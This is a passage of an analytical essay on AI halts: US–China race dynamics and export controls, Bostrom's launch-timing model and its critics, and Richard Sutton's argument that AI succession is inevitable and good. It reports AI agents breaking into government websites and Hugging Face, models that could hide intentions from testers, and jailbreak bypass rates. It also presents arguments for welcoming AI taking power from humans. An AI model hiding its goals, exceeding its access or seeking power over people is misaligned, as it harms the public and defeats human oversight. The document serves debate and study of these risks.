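The opposite danger is that the careful developer waits too long. Suppose A, which is careful, would launch a system with the 30% risk above, and B, which is careless, would launch one with a 40% risk. If A waits longer than its lead, B launches first and the delay has raised the risk by ten percentage points. Better safety research at A doesn't help if B ignores it.

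A also has to guess how far behind B is. Each month of waiting lowers A's risk by about 0.17 percentage points, while being overtaken raises the risk by about ten. Waiting another month is therefore worthwhile only if B has less than about a 1.6% chance of launching in that month. If a year of research would halve the risk, A could accept a monthly chance of about 14%. So the objection is strong when safety research is slow and the rival is close, and much weaker when research is quick. If B would be just as careful as A, being overtaken does not raise the risk.

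Anthropic argues that Chinese companies are less careful. It says that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025, and that none had published tests for chemical, biological or nuclear risks. When American government testers used a common trick to get around the safeguards of a DeepSeek model, it complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese companies also often release their models openly, which lets users remove the safeguards.

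These figures deserve weight even though Anthropic competes with the companies it criticizes. But they mostly concern misuse by customers, and a model that refuses to help criminals could still have goals of its own. The best-documented examples of that danger are American. Parrack reports that OpenAI's agents got into government websites as well as Hugging Face, and that the company has sent notices of misaligned activity to more than 100 organizations. The difference in risk between the two countries' developers could be much smaller than the ten points assumed here.

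The objection is also weaker against mild restraint. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that the safety rules people were proposing would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2%. A long halt by one country, however, can use up its whole lead. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* accepts that America can slow down without losing its lead, but calls for a serious effort by Washington to make China show restraint in return.

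### The dispute over the controls

Anthropic makes the most detailed case that the controls preserve a lead. It thinks America could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if the government closes the loopholes and stops distillation. It cites executives at Chinese AI companies who name a chip shortage as their main constraint. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* adds that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

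The upper end of Anthropic's range looks optimistic. Anthropic cites a study in which tighter controls would leave America with about 11 times China's compute. By the formula above, that would give America a lead of 11 months, while a 24-month lead would require about 180 times China's compute. Anthropic also expects help from two things the formula leaves out. Ending distillation would deprive Chinese companies of a shortcut, and more compute would let American researchers run more experiments to find better methods. If AI soon does most of the research, the benefit from those extra experiments could become very large.

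The main objection is that controls push China to build an industry that nobody can restrict. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues that Washington may be giving Huawei and the chip designer Cambricon a market opening that subsidies never could. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) likewise says Chinese policymakers have an incentive to make the whole supply chain self-reliant. China also may not need to catch up completely. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that it needs only enough chips for a competitive training run, and suggested that it could possibly keep pace until clusters reached 300,000 to 500,000 chips. The American cluster Colossus 2, however, already has the computing power of more than a million H100s.

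Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls began. IFP expects that selling American chips to China would do little to slow China's own chip industry. They are probably right that China would have wanted independence in chips anyway, but losing access to Nvidia surely gives Chinese customers more reason to buy Huawei's chips and put up with their faults.

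How much this matters depends on when dangerous AI arrives. The controls reduce China's supply of chips immediately, while a domestic industry takes years to grow. Somala and Bye think Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030. If dangerous AI arrives before then, the controls will have had most of their effect in time. If it arrives in the 2040s, the controls might by then have helped create a second source of advanced chips. A second source would also make a treaty harder to enforce, because inspectors could no longer track most of the world's best chips from one Taiwanese manufacturer.

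Others think it matters little who reaches superintelligence first, because nobody knows how to align it. If the risk of catastrophe were 95% with a careful developer and 97% with a careless one, having the careful one arrive first would reduce the risk by only two percentage points, and stopping both would reduce it far more. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to this view. Lifland considers the American lead far too short to solve alignment and puts preventing dangerous systems ahead of winning. But he still thinks the order matters, and would have the United States try to slow China down if China refused a deal and seemed determined to race.

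## Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence and what waiting costs

Whoever builds superintelligence has to decide when to launch it. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that cured diseases and reversed ageing might save many of them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs the deaths during a delay against the safety the delay could bring.

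Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view would also count future generations, who will never be born if AI kills everyone. He left the analysis from that view for later work.

In most of Bostrom's calculations, somebody eventually launches superintelligence, and a delay of months or years is still often the best choice. This counts against the futility argument, that delay is worthless if launch is inevitable. The best delay is usually under ten years, so the calculations also count against long halts.

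### The comparison with surgery

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease, while some other researchers have compared it to Russian roulette. The patient could die during surgery, but without it the disease will probably kill them within months. Postponing the operation makes sense if a better surgeon may become available, but the patient could have a fatal heart attack while waiting.

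The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would cut everyone's risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching now gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching when

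(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

The threshold is this high because superintelligence is assumed to extend life so much. If it raised the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would fall to 33%. The threshold also assumes that the alternative is never launching, which few supporters of restraint want. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. For most of the debate about halts, the launch date matters more than whether to launch at all.

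### When another year is worth waiting for

Let P(t) be the probability of catastrophe if the launch comes after t years, which earlier examples called R(t). Before the launch, people die at a yearly rate of m0 = 1/40, or 2.5%. After a successful launch the rate is m1 = 1/1,400. A person's remaining life expectancy is then

L(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − P(t)) / m1.

The part before the plus sign is the number of years the person can expect to live before the launch. The rest is the chance of being alive at the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years. L(t) is highest when its rate of change is zero, which gives

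−P′(t) = m0 × (1 − P(t)) − m1.

The left side is how much waiting another year reduces the risk of catastrophe, and the right side is the expected loss from waiting that year. During the year 2.5% of people die, but they lose the long life only if the launch would have succeeded, so the loss is multiplied by the probability of success, 1 − P(t). The small correction m1 allows for the year of life people enjoy while they wait. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the left side is larger.

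Suppose the risk starts at 50%, which is about the chance Irving (2026) gives, in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone. Suppose also that research reduces the remaining risk continuously at a rate of 10% a year. At first the risk falls by 5 percentage points a year, while the loss from waiting is only 1.2 points. As the risk shrinks, each year of research removes less of it, and each death during the wait is a greater loss because the launch would probably have gone well. The yearly gain and loss become equal after about 9.5 years, when the risk is 19%.

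| Rate at which the risk falls | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | none | 50% |
| 3% a year | 4.1 years | 44% |
| 10% a year | 9.5 years | 19% |
| 20% a year | 7.7 years | 11% |
| 50% a year | 4.8 years | 5% |

Both very slow and very fast progress shorten the wait. At 1% a year, research removes only half a percentage point of risk in the first year, less than the 1.2 points lost by waiting that year, so launching immediately is best. At 50% a year, research removes most of the risk within a few years and soon has little left to remove. The longest wait, about 9.6 years, comes at a rate of around 8%. Bostrom's own figures are 9.4 years at 10% and 3.9 years at 50%, because he takes a 50% rate to mean that the risk halves in a year, while a continuous rate of 50% reduces it by 39%.

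The formula can also be used to value halts that fail. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, an immediate launch gives people an average of 700 more years of life, and the best wait gives them 899. If governments aimed for the best wait but their halt collapsed after three years, people would still get an average of 821 years, which is about three-fifths of the possible gain over an immediate launch. If it collapsed after one year, they would get 749. A halt of more than about 28 years would be worse than an immediate launch, because the deaths before the launch would outweigh the better odds for everyone still alive.

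The gain is much smaller in the earlier example, where the risk starts at 30% and falls by two percentage points a year. The wait under the rule is just over six years, but it raises life expectancy only from 980 years to 994.

### How much the answer depends on the assumptions

The model probably overstates the harm of waiting. The 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites amount to about 0.75% of humanity a year, less than a third of the 2.5% in his formula. He gets the higher figure by assuming that people have 40 years left on average and are equally likely to die in any year. But most people alive today are fairly young and will die late in that period. If the death rate stayed at 0.75%, the best wait in the 10% case would be about 21 years instead of 9.5, and even in the 1% case it would be better to wait than to launch immediately. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they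 age, so the best wait in the 10% case is somewhere between 9.5 and 21 years.

Bostrom also changes what people are assumed to value. For a starting risk of 50%, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waits:

| Version of the model | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| People value each later year of life 3% less | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
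| As above, and life after the launch is twice as good | none | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| As above, and extra years matter less to people who already have many | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

People who care less about the distant future have less reason to hurry towards a life of 1,400 years, so they should wait longer. A better life after the launch is a reason to launch sooner. These changes hardly matter when research is quick, but at 1% a year the best wait varies with them from nothing to 29 years. People disagree about which column is realistic. Lifland expects researchers to need many years to make the risk very small, while Amodei hopes that even one or two years would achieve a great deal.

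A count of years also leaves out much of what people would lose from a halt. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats AI as the source of nearly all future growth and compares pausing it to pausing electricity in 1880, which would have delayed most other technologies as well. Bostrom's model can represent this growth as a better life after the launch. But he found that making that life 1,000 times better changes the best launch time little more than a modest improvement does, because once the gain is large, people should mainly try to maximize their chance of living to receive it.

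The best date also differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that superintelligence is supposed to bring, so they lose almost nothing by waiting while they stay that healthy. Someone with a 20% chance of dying each year should want an immediate launch even when the risk is 50% and falling at 10% a year. Bostrom adds that poor and unhappy people have less to lose and more to gain, and concludes that a society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members should launch sooner.

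### A short wait once the system exists

In a more detailed version of the model, safety research speeds up once superintelligence is ready to launch, because researchers can test the real system and use it in their work. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next 12 months, 5% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that.

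If the risk is 50% when the system is ready, it falls to 35% after 3.6 months and 26% after 1.3 years. The developer should then launch, because waiting another year would lower the risk by only about 1.3 percentage points, and the basic rule requires about 1.8 to justify a year's delay. The best wait in this scenario is 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5%, and 6.3 years for 80% or more.

Bostrom then lets the planner choose how quickly to reach this point. Suppose AI would ordinarily take another five years to get there, with the risk falling by 5% a year during that time. If the risk starts at 50%, the planner would do best to build the system immediately and then wait 1.3 years before launching it. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His result is an argument against halting now, much like Amodei's remark that people would have learned little from alignment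 research on the models of 2023.

A fixed wait is also worse than one that depends on test results. When Bostrom adds imperfect safety tests to the model, developers launch early if the system keeps passing and hold it back if it keeps failing. In one scenario, the tests lengthen the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, they shorten the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raise the risk.

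This advice depends on a burst of safety progress that nobody has yet observed, and on the developer safely holding a finished superintelligence for more than a year. The model assumes catastrophe can happen only at launch, but a misaligned superintelligence could do harm during testing, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. A wait of 1.3 years is also longer than any American company's lead, so it would require an agreement among those companies, and probably with China, before any of them had the system. Racing to build it first would make such an agreement harder to reach.

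### How a halt could go wrong

Bostrom doesn't claim that his results support any particular policy, because nobody controls the date of the launch. He lists more than a dozen ways a halt, or a campaign for one, could backfire. If a halt comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to stop later, when stopping would help more. If the rules exempt national security, AI development could move into secret military projects with weaker oversight. If warnings are ignored and no catastrophe follows, the public may stop believing the people who gave them. A halt could also cause a recession or leave a dangerous overhang.

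The danger of a halt depends on who imposes it. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead by pausing, because this needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer but might outlive its purpose. A worldwide ban has the greatest chance of becoming permanent, because it would leave no country where development could continue, and its enforcers could gain totalitarian power. So Bostrom sees it as partly an advantage if restraint is sure to run out, while the futility argument treats this as a reason not to try.

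### Counting future generations

Bostrom reached a very different conclusion in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, which took the impersonal view. If humanity survives, it could spread through space and last for billions of years, so most of the people who could ever live have not yet been born. On this view, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. If a good future would last a billion years and each year is worth about the same, a ten-million-year delay loses 1% of its value, which equals the expected loss from one percentage point of extinction risk.

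Delay itself then does almost no harm, but some other catastrophe could destroy humanity during the wait. Carlsmith roughly estimated that danger at 0.1% a year. If the starting risk is again 50% and a safe superintelligence would remove the danger, using this figure instead of the death rate in the rule makes the waits much longer.

| Rate at which the risk falls | Wait, counting only people alive now | Wait, counting future generations |
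|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | none | 170 years |
| 10% a year | 9.5 years | 39 years |
| 50% a year | 4.8 years | 11 years |

Few people think governments could maintain a halt for 39 years, let alone 170. But a halt much shorter than the ideal is worth even more on the impersonal view than on the person-affecting one. In the 10% case, a one-year halt lowers the risk by almost five percentage points, while the loss from waiting is less than a tenth of a point.

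Most people probably care about future generations to some extent without putting them above everything else. In the basic model, even a small concern for them is enough to turn a short delay into a long one. A commenter on LessWrong reran the model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, people who care only about themselves do best to wait eight months, and they can expect 1,120 more years of life. People willing to accept 1,008 years instead can wait 11 years, which lowers the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%.

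### Häggström's objections and Bostrom's replies

Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, calls Bostrom one of the biggest influences on his own thinking about AI and says that Bostrom's paper came as a shock. He objects that it counts only people alive today, although Bostrom's earlier work helped to found longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously. He also thinks the model misrepresents the people it does count, because he doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000.

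Häggström also complains that Bostrom writes nothing about consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. He is also angry that Bostrom can disown any reckless policy based on the paper by saying he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström holds him responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leave the impersonal one for a future that may never come.

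Kulveit raised similar objections in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, pointing out that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that the surgery analogy leaves out the patient's own wishes. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately. He added that people also care about their parents, and that old parents benefit from an earlier launch. On the surgery analogy, he said that a patient can use an analysis of the risks and still make the final decision.

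Bostrom reasonably defends studying one moral view at a time, as philosophers often do, but the paper does not always keep to this. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, noted that the paper calls surgery the appropriate analogy without adding that this is true only on the person-affecting view. Bostrom's reply about the patient also leaves the question of consent mostly open, because a patient who chooses an operation risks only their own life, while a company that launches superintelligence risks everyone's.

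Habryka also argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's survival on tiny chances of immortality. Under the model, launching is never worthwhile if the chance of success is below 3%. But if a medieval king could have taken a gamble with a 4% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 96% chance of killing everyone, taking it would have been better under the basic model than never gambling at all. Bostrom answered that governments care much more about their present citizens than about people who might live in distant ages, so the person-affecting view is closer to how they decide. Habryka replied that governments also plan for nuclear waste and climate change, and that politicians would be horrified by human extinction even if everyone alive had a happy life first.

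Other readers wanted Bostrom to consider other ways of saving lives. Medicine might slow ageing without superintelligence, perhaps with help from narrower AI systems, and people would then lose less by waiting. The paper does test this. In the scenario described earlier, with a 50% risk when the system is ready, the best wait grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years if deaths fall immediately to the level that superintelligence would bring. Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but pointed out that progress in the field has been slow.

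### The fear that a halt would never end

Nearly everyone alive today would lose the chance of a much longer life if a halt became permanent. Matthew Barnett argued in his 2023 essay on indefinite pauses that governments would extend a temporary halt by default. If companies had to prove a new system safe before they could resume, they might fail for decades or even centuries, because a dangerous system could hide its intentions from its testers. The overhang would also grow as the halt continued, making the halt more frightening to lift.

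If investors left during a pause, as wolajacy expects, AI development would depend on cheaper chips alone, so progress would be much slower but would not end. If computing power per dollar grew 1.3-fold a year, as in an earlier example, it would increase a thousandfold in about 26 years. In the model's 50% and 10% case, a delay of that length leaves people about as well off as an immediate launch.

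Bostrom describes how a halt could become permanent even if everyone meant to end it. Governments could keep postponing a frightening launch, as a swimmer who dreads cold water may keep deciding to go in a minute later. The people in charge may also be healthy enough to prefer waiting another few decades, and by then a new group with the same preference will have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this if several countries or companies could launch. He worries more about a single dominant power, or an international body that can choose the date.

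Grace thinks the risk of a very long halt is low. She compares people who worry about it to someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out for fear of never getting warm again. In her view, these people must believe that people today are far more capable of acting than people in the future will be, since they would accept huge dangers to make the decision themselves. She also thinks regulating AI too little would do far more harm than regulating it too much.

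Grace's answer works well against the idea that people would forget about superintelligence or lose interest in it, but less well against Bostrom's examples, in which people remember it and keep putting it off. It also does little to reassure people who are old or ill now, because they would die before a 50-year halt ended.

A halt cannot both last forever, as some fear, and eventually fail, as the futility argument assumes. A critic who is unsure which will happen has to estimate how likely each outcome is and count the benefits of a temporary halt.

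In the basic model's 50% and 10% case, people can expect 899 more years of life if they wait 9.5 years, 700 if they launch immediately, and 40 if the halt becomes permanent. At those values, a 9.5-year halt is worth attempting if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 23%. In the earlier example, with a 30% risk that falls by two percentage points a year, a five-year halt adds only about 13 years to a life expectancy of 980, so even a 1.4% chance of permanence would cancel the benefit. Someone who holds the person-affecting view and expects slow safety progress therefore has good reason to worry about a permanent halt, even if it is unlikely.

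## Richard Sutton's argument that AI succession is inevitable and should be welcomed

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, argues that AI succession, in which AI systems take power from humans, is inevitable and that people should embrace it and be proud of it. He helped found reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Most people in the debate about halts would consider AI succession a disaster, but if Sutton is right, a halt only postpones something good.

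### The forecast

Sutton gave four premises in Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*.

1. Humanity has no shared view of how to run the world, and no government or organization that could impose one.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent agents will inevitably gain resources and power.

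Sutton concludes that power will pass either to AI or to humans who have augmented themselves with it. Including augmented humans makes the forecast more likely to be right, but less dramatic. Torres, a philosopher and critic of Silicon Valley, argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that the usual label hides the difference between these two outcomes. Many technologists who reject replacement by separate AI systems still hope that transformed versions of themselves will replace ordinary humans.

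None of Sutton's premises includes a date. In July 2026 he gave a 10% chance that people will deeply understand intelligence by 2030 and a 50% chance that they will by 2040, as Jin (2026) reported in *“经验时代”的ChatGPT时刻何时到来？*. A forecast this imprecise is compatible with a ten-year halt, or even several such halts.

Countries can agree on one prohibition even though they have no shared view of how to run the world. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about most things in 1968 and still negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Sutton can reply that such an agreement only has to fail once. Sutton's claims about research resemble Mechanize's argument that somebody will eventually build whatever is possible and useful.

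The claim about power is the weakest. The most intelligent people seldom run countries, and an intelligent system gains power only if it seeks power or people give it power. Alignment researchers are trying to build systems that would leave important decisions to people. But companies already hand more and more work to AI because it is cheap and fast, so power could pass to AI gradually without any system seizing it.

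Sutton calls all four premises "clear and sure to happen". But if each had an independent 90% chance of coming true this century, the chance of all four coming true would be about 66%. That chance would be higher over a much longer period. Patel accepted the whole argument. The rest of this discussion assumes that the forecast is right.

### Why Sutton welcomes it

Several of Sutton's reasons for welcoming succession don't depend on its being inevitable. He points out that people have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and that building an intelligent machine would be a great success in that effort. *Rich Sutton, A.M. Turing Award Winner*, a profile by Amii, the Alberta research institute where he works, quotes him calling the understanding of intelligence "one of the few great goods in the universe".

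He also takes what he calls the point of view of the universe. In his account, dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed minds. Living things reproduce without knowing how they work, so parents can have an intelligent child without understanding intelligence. Designers who understood it could deliberately improve a mind, and the minds they built could design others.

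Some of Sutton's reasons are political. He thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him open to change. He considers it aggressive to insist on one future for everybody, because people want different futures and would fight over them. In NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he says many calls for AI safety are really calls for central control, which could become authoritarian. He would rather have many people and AI systems cooperate without a central authority.

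Finally, Sutton thinks humans would wrong powerful AI systems by keeping them as slaves. At a 2023 conference that Rifat describes in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he suggested treating some of them more like citizens, but not systems such as self-driving cars. He told Patel that people can choose whether to see AI systems as their offspring or as strangers.

These are serious reasons, but they support less than Sutton claims. Researchers could understand intelligence completely without giving AI any power. Companies don't understand very well how the models they build today work, so anyone who admires designed and understood minds has a reason to wait until people can make them. Sutton thinks language models are a dead end.

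Sutton's fear of central control resembles Carlsmith's worry about whoever enforces a worldwide halt. But if the most intelligent agents gain most of the power, as Sutton predicts, succession could concentrate power too. The concern about slavery is also a reason to delay, since people cannot enslave minds that do not yet exist, and a halt would give them time to decide what they would owe such minds.

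Patel objected that kinship does not make a transfer of power safe. The Nazis were human, he said, and people would still worry about handing the future to a generation of Nazis. He added that a Russian tired of the tsar should have asked what kind of revolution it was before joining it. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, but warned them against feeling entitled to control it.

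### From "will happen" to "should be embraced"

In the summary of *The future of AI*, a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) presents inevitability as a reason for approval. He describes AI as the inevitable next big step in the universe's development, "in which case it should be embraced".

Sutton's four premises are all about what will happen, so they cannot by themselves show that anyone should embrace it. A conclusion about what people should do needs at least one premise about what is good or right. The philosopher David Hume identified this problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), where he noticed that writers on morality often move from what *is* the case to what people *ought* to do without explaining the step.

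One way to fill the gap is to add that people should embrace whatever is inevitable, but death is a counterexample. Everybody will die, but medicine is still worth having because it changes when and how people die, and how much they suffer first. Murder is still wrong even though the victim would have died eventually. Sutton does not seem to embrace death just because it is inevitable, either. China Daily's *图灵奖获得者萨顿：AI如何理解死亡* (2026) reports his suggestion that people may one day be able to rebuild their minds digitally after they die.

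Another argument for welcoming AI succession is that people should embrace each new stage in the development of the universe. But people don't need to be proud of every new stage. For example, the sun will probably make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years.

The comparison with death applies most directly to people who expect succession to kill everyone. A LessWrong commenter called random developer expects that even a halt would end in superintelligence and the loss of human control. The commenter still supports a halt because delaying everyone's death by ten years would give eight billion people ten more years each, or about 80 billion years of human life in total.

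However, the comparison doesn't show that succession would be bad, since some inevitable changes are welcome. Parents know that their children's generation will take over from them, and most are glad of it. But they are glad because of who their children are and how they have raised them, and they would be horrified if their children took over by force before growing up. Sutton's other reasons may justify similar gladness about AI, but if so, they would justify it even if succession were avoidable.

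### What "ought implies can" removes

A more careful defender of Sutton could drop the claim that inevitable things are good and argue only that nobody has a duty to stop them. This argument relies on the principle that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, which philosophers call "ought implies can" and often trace to Immanuel Kant. If nobody can prevent succession forever, nobody has a duty to prevent it forever, so a government that maintained a halt for 30 years before losing control would not have failed in any such duty.

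This argument is sound but limited, and much depends on what "can" means. If every government and company chose not to build superintelligence, there would be none, so in that sense humanity can prevent succession. Sutton argues that humanity will not make this choice together. If a crowd could lift a car off a trapped child but can't agree to try, no single bystander has a duty to lift it alone, but each still has a duty to call on the others to help. Similarly, a company that cannot stop AI by itself may still have a duty to work for an agreement.

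The principle also removes only the duty to prevent succession forever. It does not permit anyone to cause succession, just as being unable to prevent every fire does not permit arson. People keep whatever duties they had about what they can still change.

Sutton values some delays even though he knows they will end. Jin (2026), in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, reports Sutton's view that nobody can keep a technical secret forever, but that his new company needs to protect some of its ideas for a while to pay for research. If temporarily delaying the spread of an idea can be worthwhile for a company's income, it can also be worthwhile for safety.

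People can also influence how succession happens. Sutton told Patel that any change should be voluntary rather than imposed, and called this a very important point, but the condition is demanding. Teslo (2026) reports in *Building an unpopular world* that the polling firm Blue Rose Research surveyed slightly more than 2,000 Americans and found that they did not regard Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia as desirable. It is also hard to see how people could voluntarily accept something they have no power to refuse. Each person might be free to decline a brain implant, but those who declined would still live in a world that others controlled.

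Humans will also care a great deal about how their successors treat them. A gradual change under laws that people had agreed on might leave them with property, political rights and enough to live on, while a violent one might leave them with nothing. Sutton's premises are compatible with either outcome. He acknowledged to Patel that succession could have bad outcomes as well as good ones, although a few months earlier he had called the likely result of AI development an "unalloyed good".

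The character of the successors may matter most, since it would affect everything that came after. Patel suggested treating AI as parents treat children, teaching it to be honest and to refuse harmful requests, but not planning its whole life. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone shares. Patel doubted it, but said this does not stop parents from giving their children a good education. In his 2025 lecture in Singapore, Sutton instead proposed changing the world around AI systems so that cooperation would come naturally to them. Building a world like that would take time, which a halt could provide.

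### "If I don't build it, someone else will"

An engineer or a company can accept all these duties and still say that refusing to build AI would make no difference. People have long used this excuse. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* quotes Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, as saying in 2002 that if Britain closed its defence industry, someone else would supply the arms.

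The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if nobody did the work, but says, correctly, that another scientist would take the job. Glover took this seriously because he thought the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. He also noted that a hired killer could use the same excuse.

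Glover first distinguished making no difference from making a very small one. He imagined 100 armed bandits who each steal a different villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but the villagers are just as hungry as before. Glover concluded that each person is responsible for a share of the harm they cause together, even if nobody could notice that share on its own.

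AI research has this structure. Suppose the 5,000 or so technical researchers at the leading companies together bring superintelligence five years closer. Each researcher's share is about nine hours. In the earlier invented example, the risk of catastrophe falls by two percentage points a year, so a researcher who refused to do the work, and delayed superintelligence by nine hours, would prevent about 160,000 deaths on average. About 60,000 people die of all causes in that time, and superintelligence might have saved many of them. If a replacement did nine-tenths of the work, both figures would fall to a tenth, with 16,000 deaths prevented and 6,000 occurring during the delay. The exact numbers aren't reliable, but they illustrate how a tiny share of an enormous effect can still be large.

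If the replacement is just as good and starts on the same day, the refusal has no direct effect. People often respond by asking what would happen if everybody took such jobs. Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, argued that this question does not help, because a full description of the situation includes the fact that someone else would do the work, and the answer is then the same as before.

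He found the side effects more promising. Someone who turns the job down can look for more useful work, while whoever takes it instead might not have done anything useful otherwise. Refusing on principle can make the work less respectable among colleagues, and it lets the person who refused campaign against the work without seeming a hypocrite. People who spend years doing work they believe is wrong may also damage their honesty and self-respect.

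Glover used the word "spirals" for side effects that build on themselves. When people sell a falling currency, confidence drops and more people sell. Geoffrey Irving argues that each company that stops makes it easier for the next to stop, which would be a spiral of this kind. "Someone else will do it" may be true of the first engineer to refuse but not of the thousandth, because replacements would be running out. A treaty is meant to achieve the same result by stopping everyone at once.

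Glover admitted that side effects do not always settle the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other job offers might do more good by accepting the job. Many people would still say the scientist should refuse. Glover named this view the Solzhenitsyn principle after the Russian novelist, who said that a brave person might not be able to keep lies out of the world but could refuse to take part in them.

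The philosopher Bernard Williams had defended a similar view with a story about a traveller in South America who finds soldiers about to shoot 20 captives. The soldiers offer to free 19 if he shoots one himself. Williams denied that the answer was obvious, because people who treat their deepest moral feelings as mere discomfort lose part of themselves, but he did not insist that the traveller should refuse. Glover replied that refusing to kill one captive when doing so would save 19 gives too much weight to one's own virtue. He added that moral feelings can mislead, as when an atheist feels guilty about missing church.

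The story resembles a careful AI company's argument that it should build superintelligence because otherwise a careless one will. But the traveller knows that his shot will save 19 people, while the company must guess whether its involvement makes the outcome safer or only speeds up the race. If the company relies on this excuse, it should at least be more careful than its rivals in practice, support rules that would bind them all, and stop if the excuse is no longer true.

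Another possible reply appeals to fairness. Glover thought fairness mattered only when one person's failure to help makes things harder for others, as when someone stops helping to push a car. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for a Pomona College ethics course, answers that unfairness can be bad even when it burdens nobody. Either view counts against a company that races ahead while its rivals hold back, because the company takes advantage of their restraint and makes it harder to keep up.

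### Preparing, resigning, welcoming and hastening

People who agree that succession is coming can take very different attitudes to it, and each attitude needs some further belief.

| Attitude | What it needs besides inevitability |
|---|---|
| Preparing for succession | Preparation would improve the outcome by enough to be worth the effort |
| Resigning oneself to it | Nothing that people can still do would improve its date, manner or result enough to matter |
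| Welcoming it | Succession would be better than what would otherwise happen |
| Hastening it | Succession would be good, the benefits of an earlier date would outweigh those of waiting, and those who hasten it are entitled to impose it on everyone else |

Preparing for succession is the easiest response to justify. Even a 10% chance of succession would be a good reason to prepare for it, just as people insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen. Work on alignment, laws about AI and plans for people who lose their jobs can all be worthwhile whether or not succession is inevitable.

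Resignation needs much more support than a forecast that superintelligence will arrive. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), Teslo describes a conversation with someone at a large AI company who expects a superintelligence to rule humanity permanently. He told her that he did not prefer this outcome, but that superintelligence was something "we cannot stop at this point". He may be right about that and still be able to influence a great deal. By helping to build the technology, he was also hastening an outcome that he said he did not prefer. If he inferred from his forecast that his own choices do not matter, he would be repeating the mistake in the ancient lazy argument against calling a doctor.

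People who welcome succession must judge that the result would be good. Elon Musk seemed to do so in October 2026, when he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (a bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one). Torres (2026) notes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace humanity. Someone could share this hope and still want succession to come later.

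Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism, wants AI to advance as fast as possible. He has written that the movement "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). His wish for faster progress, like Mechanize's wish to speed up automation, makes sense only if people can change how soon these developments happen.

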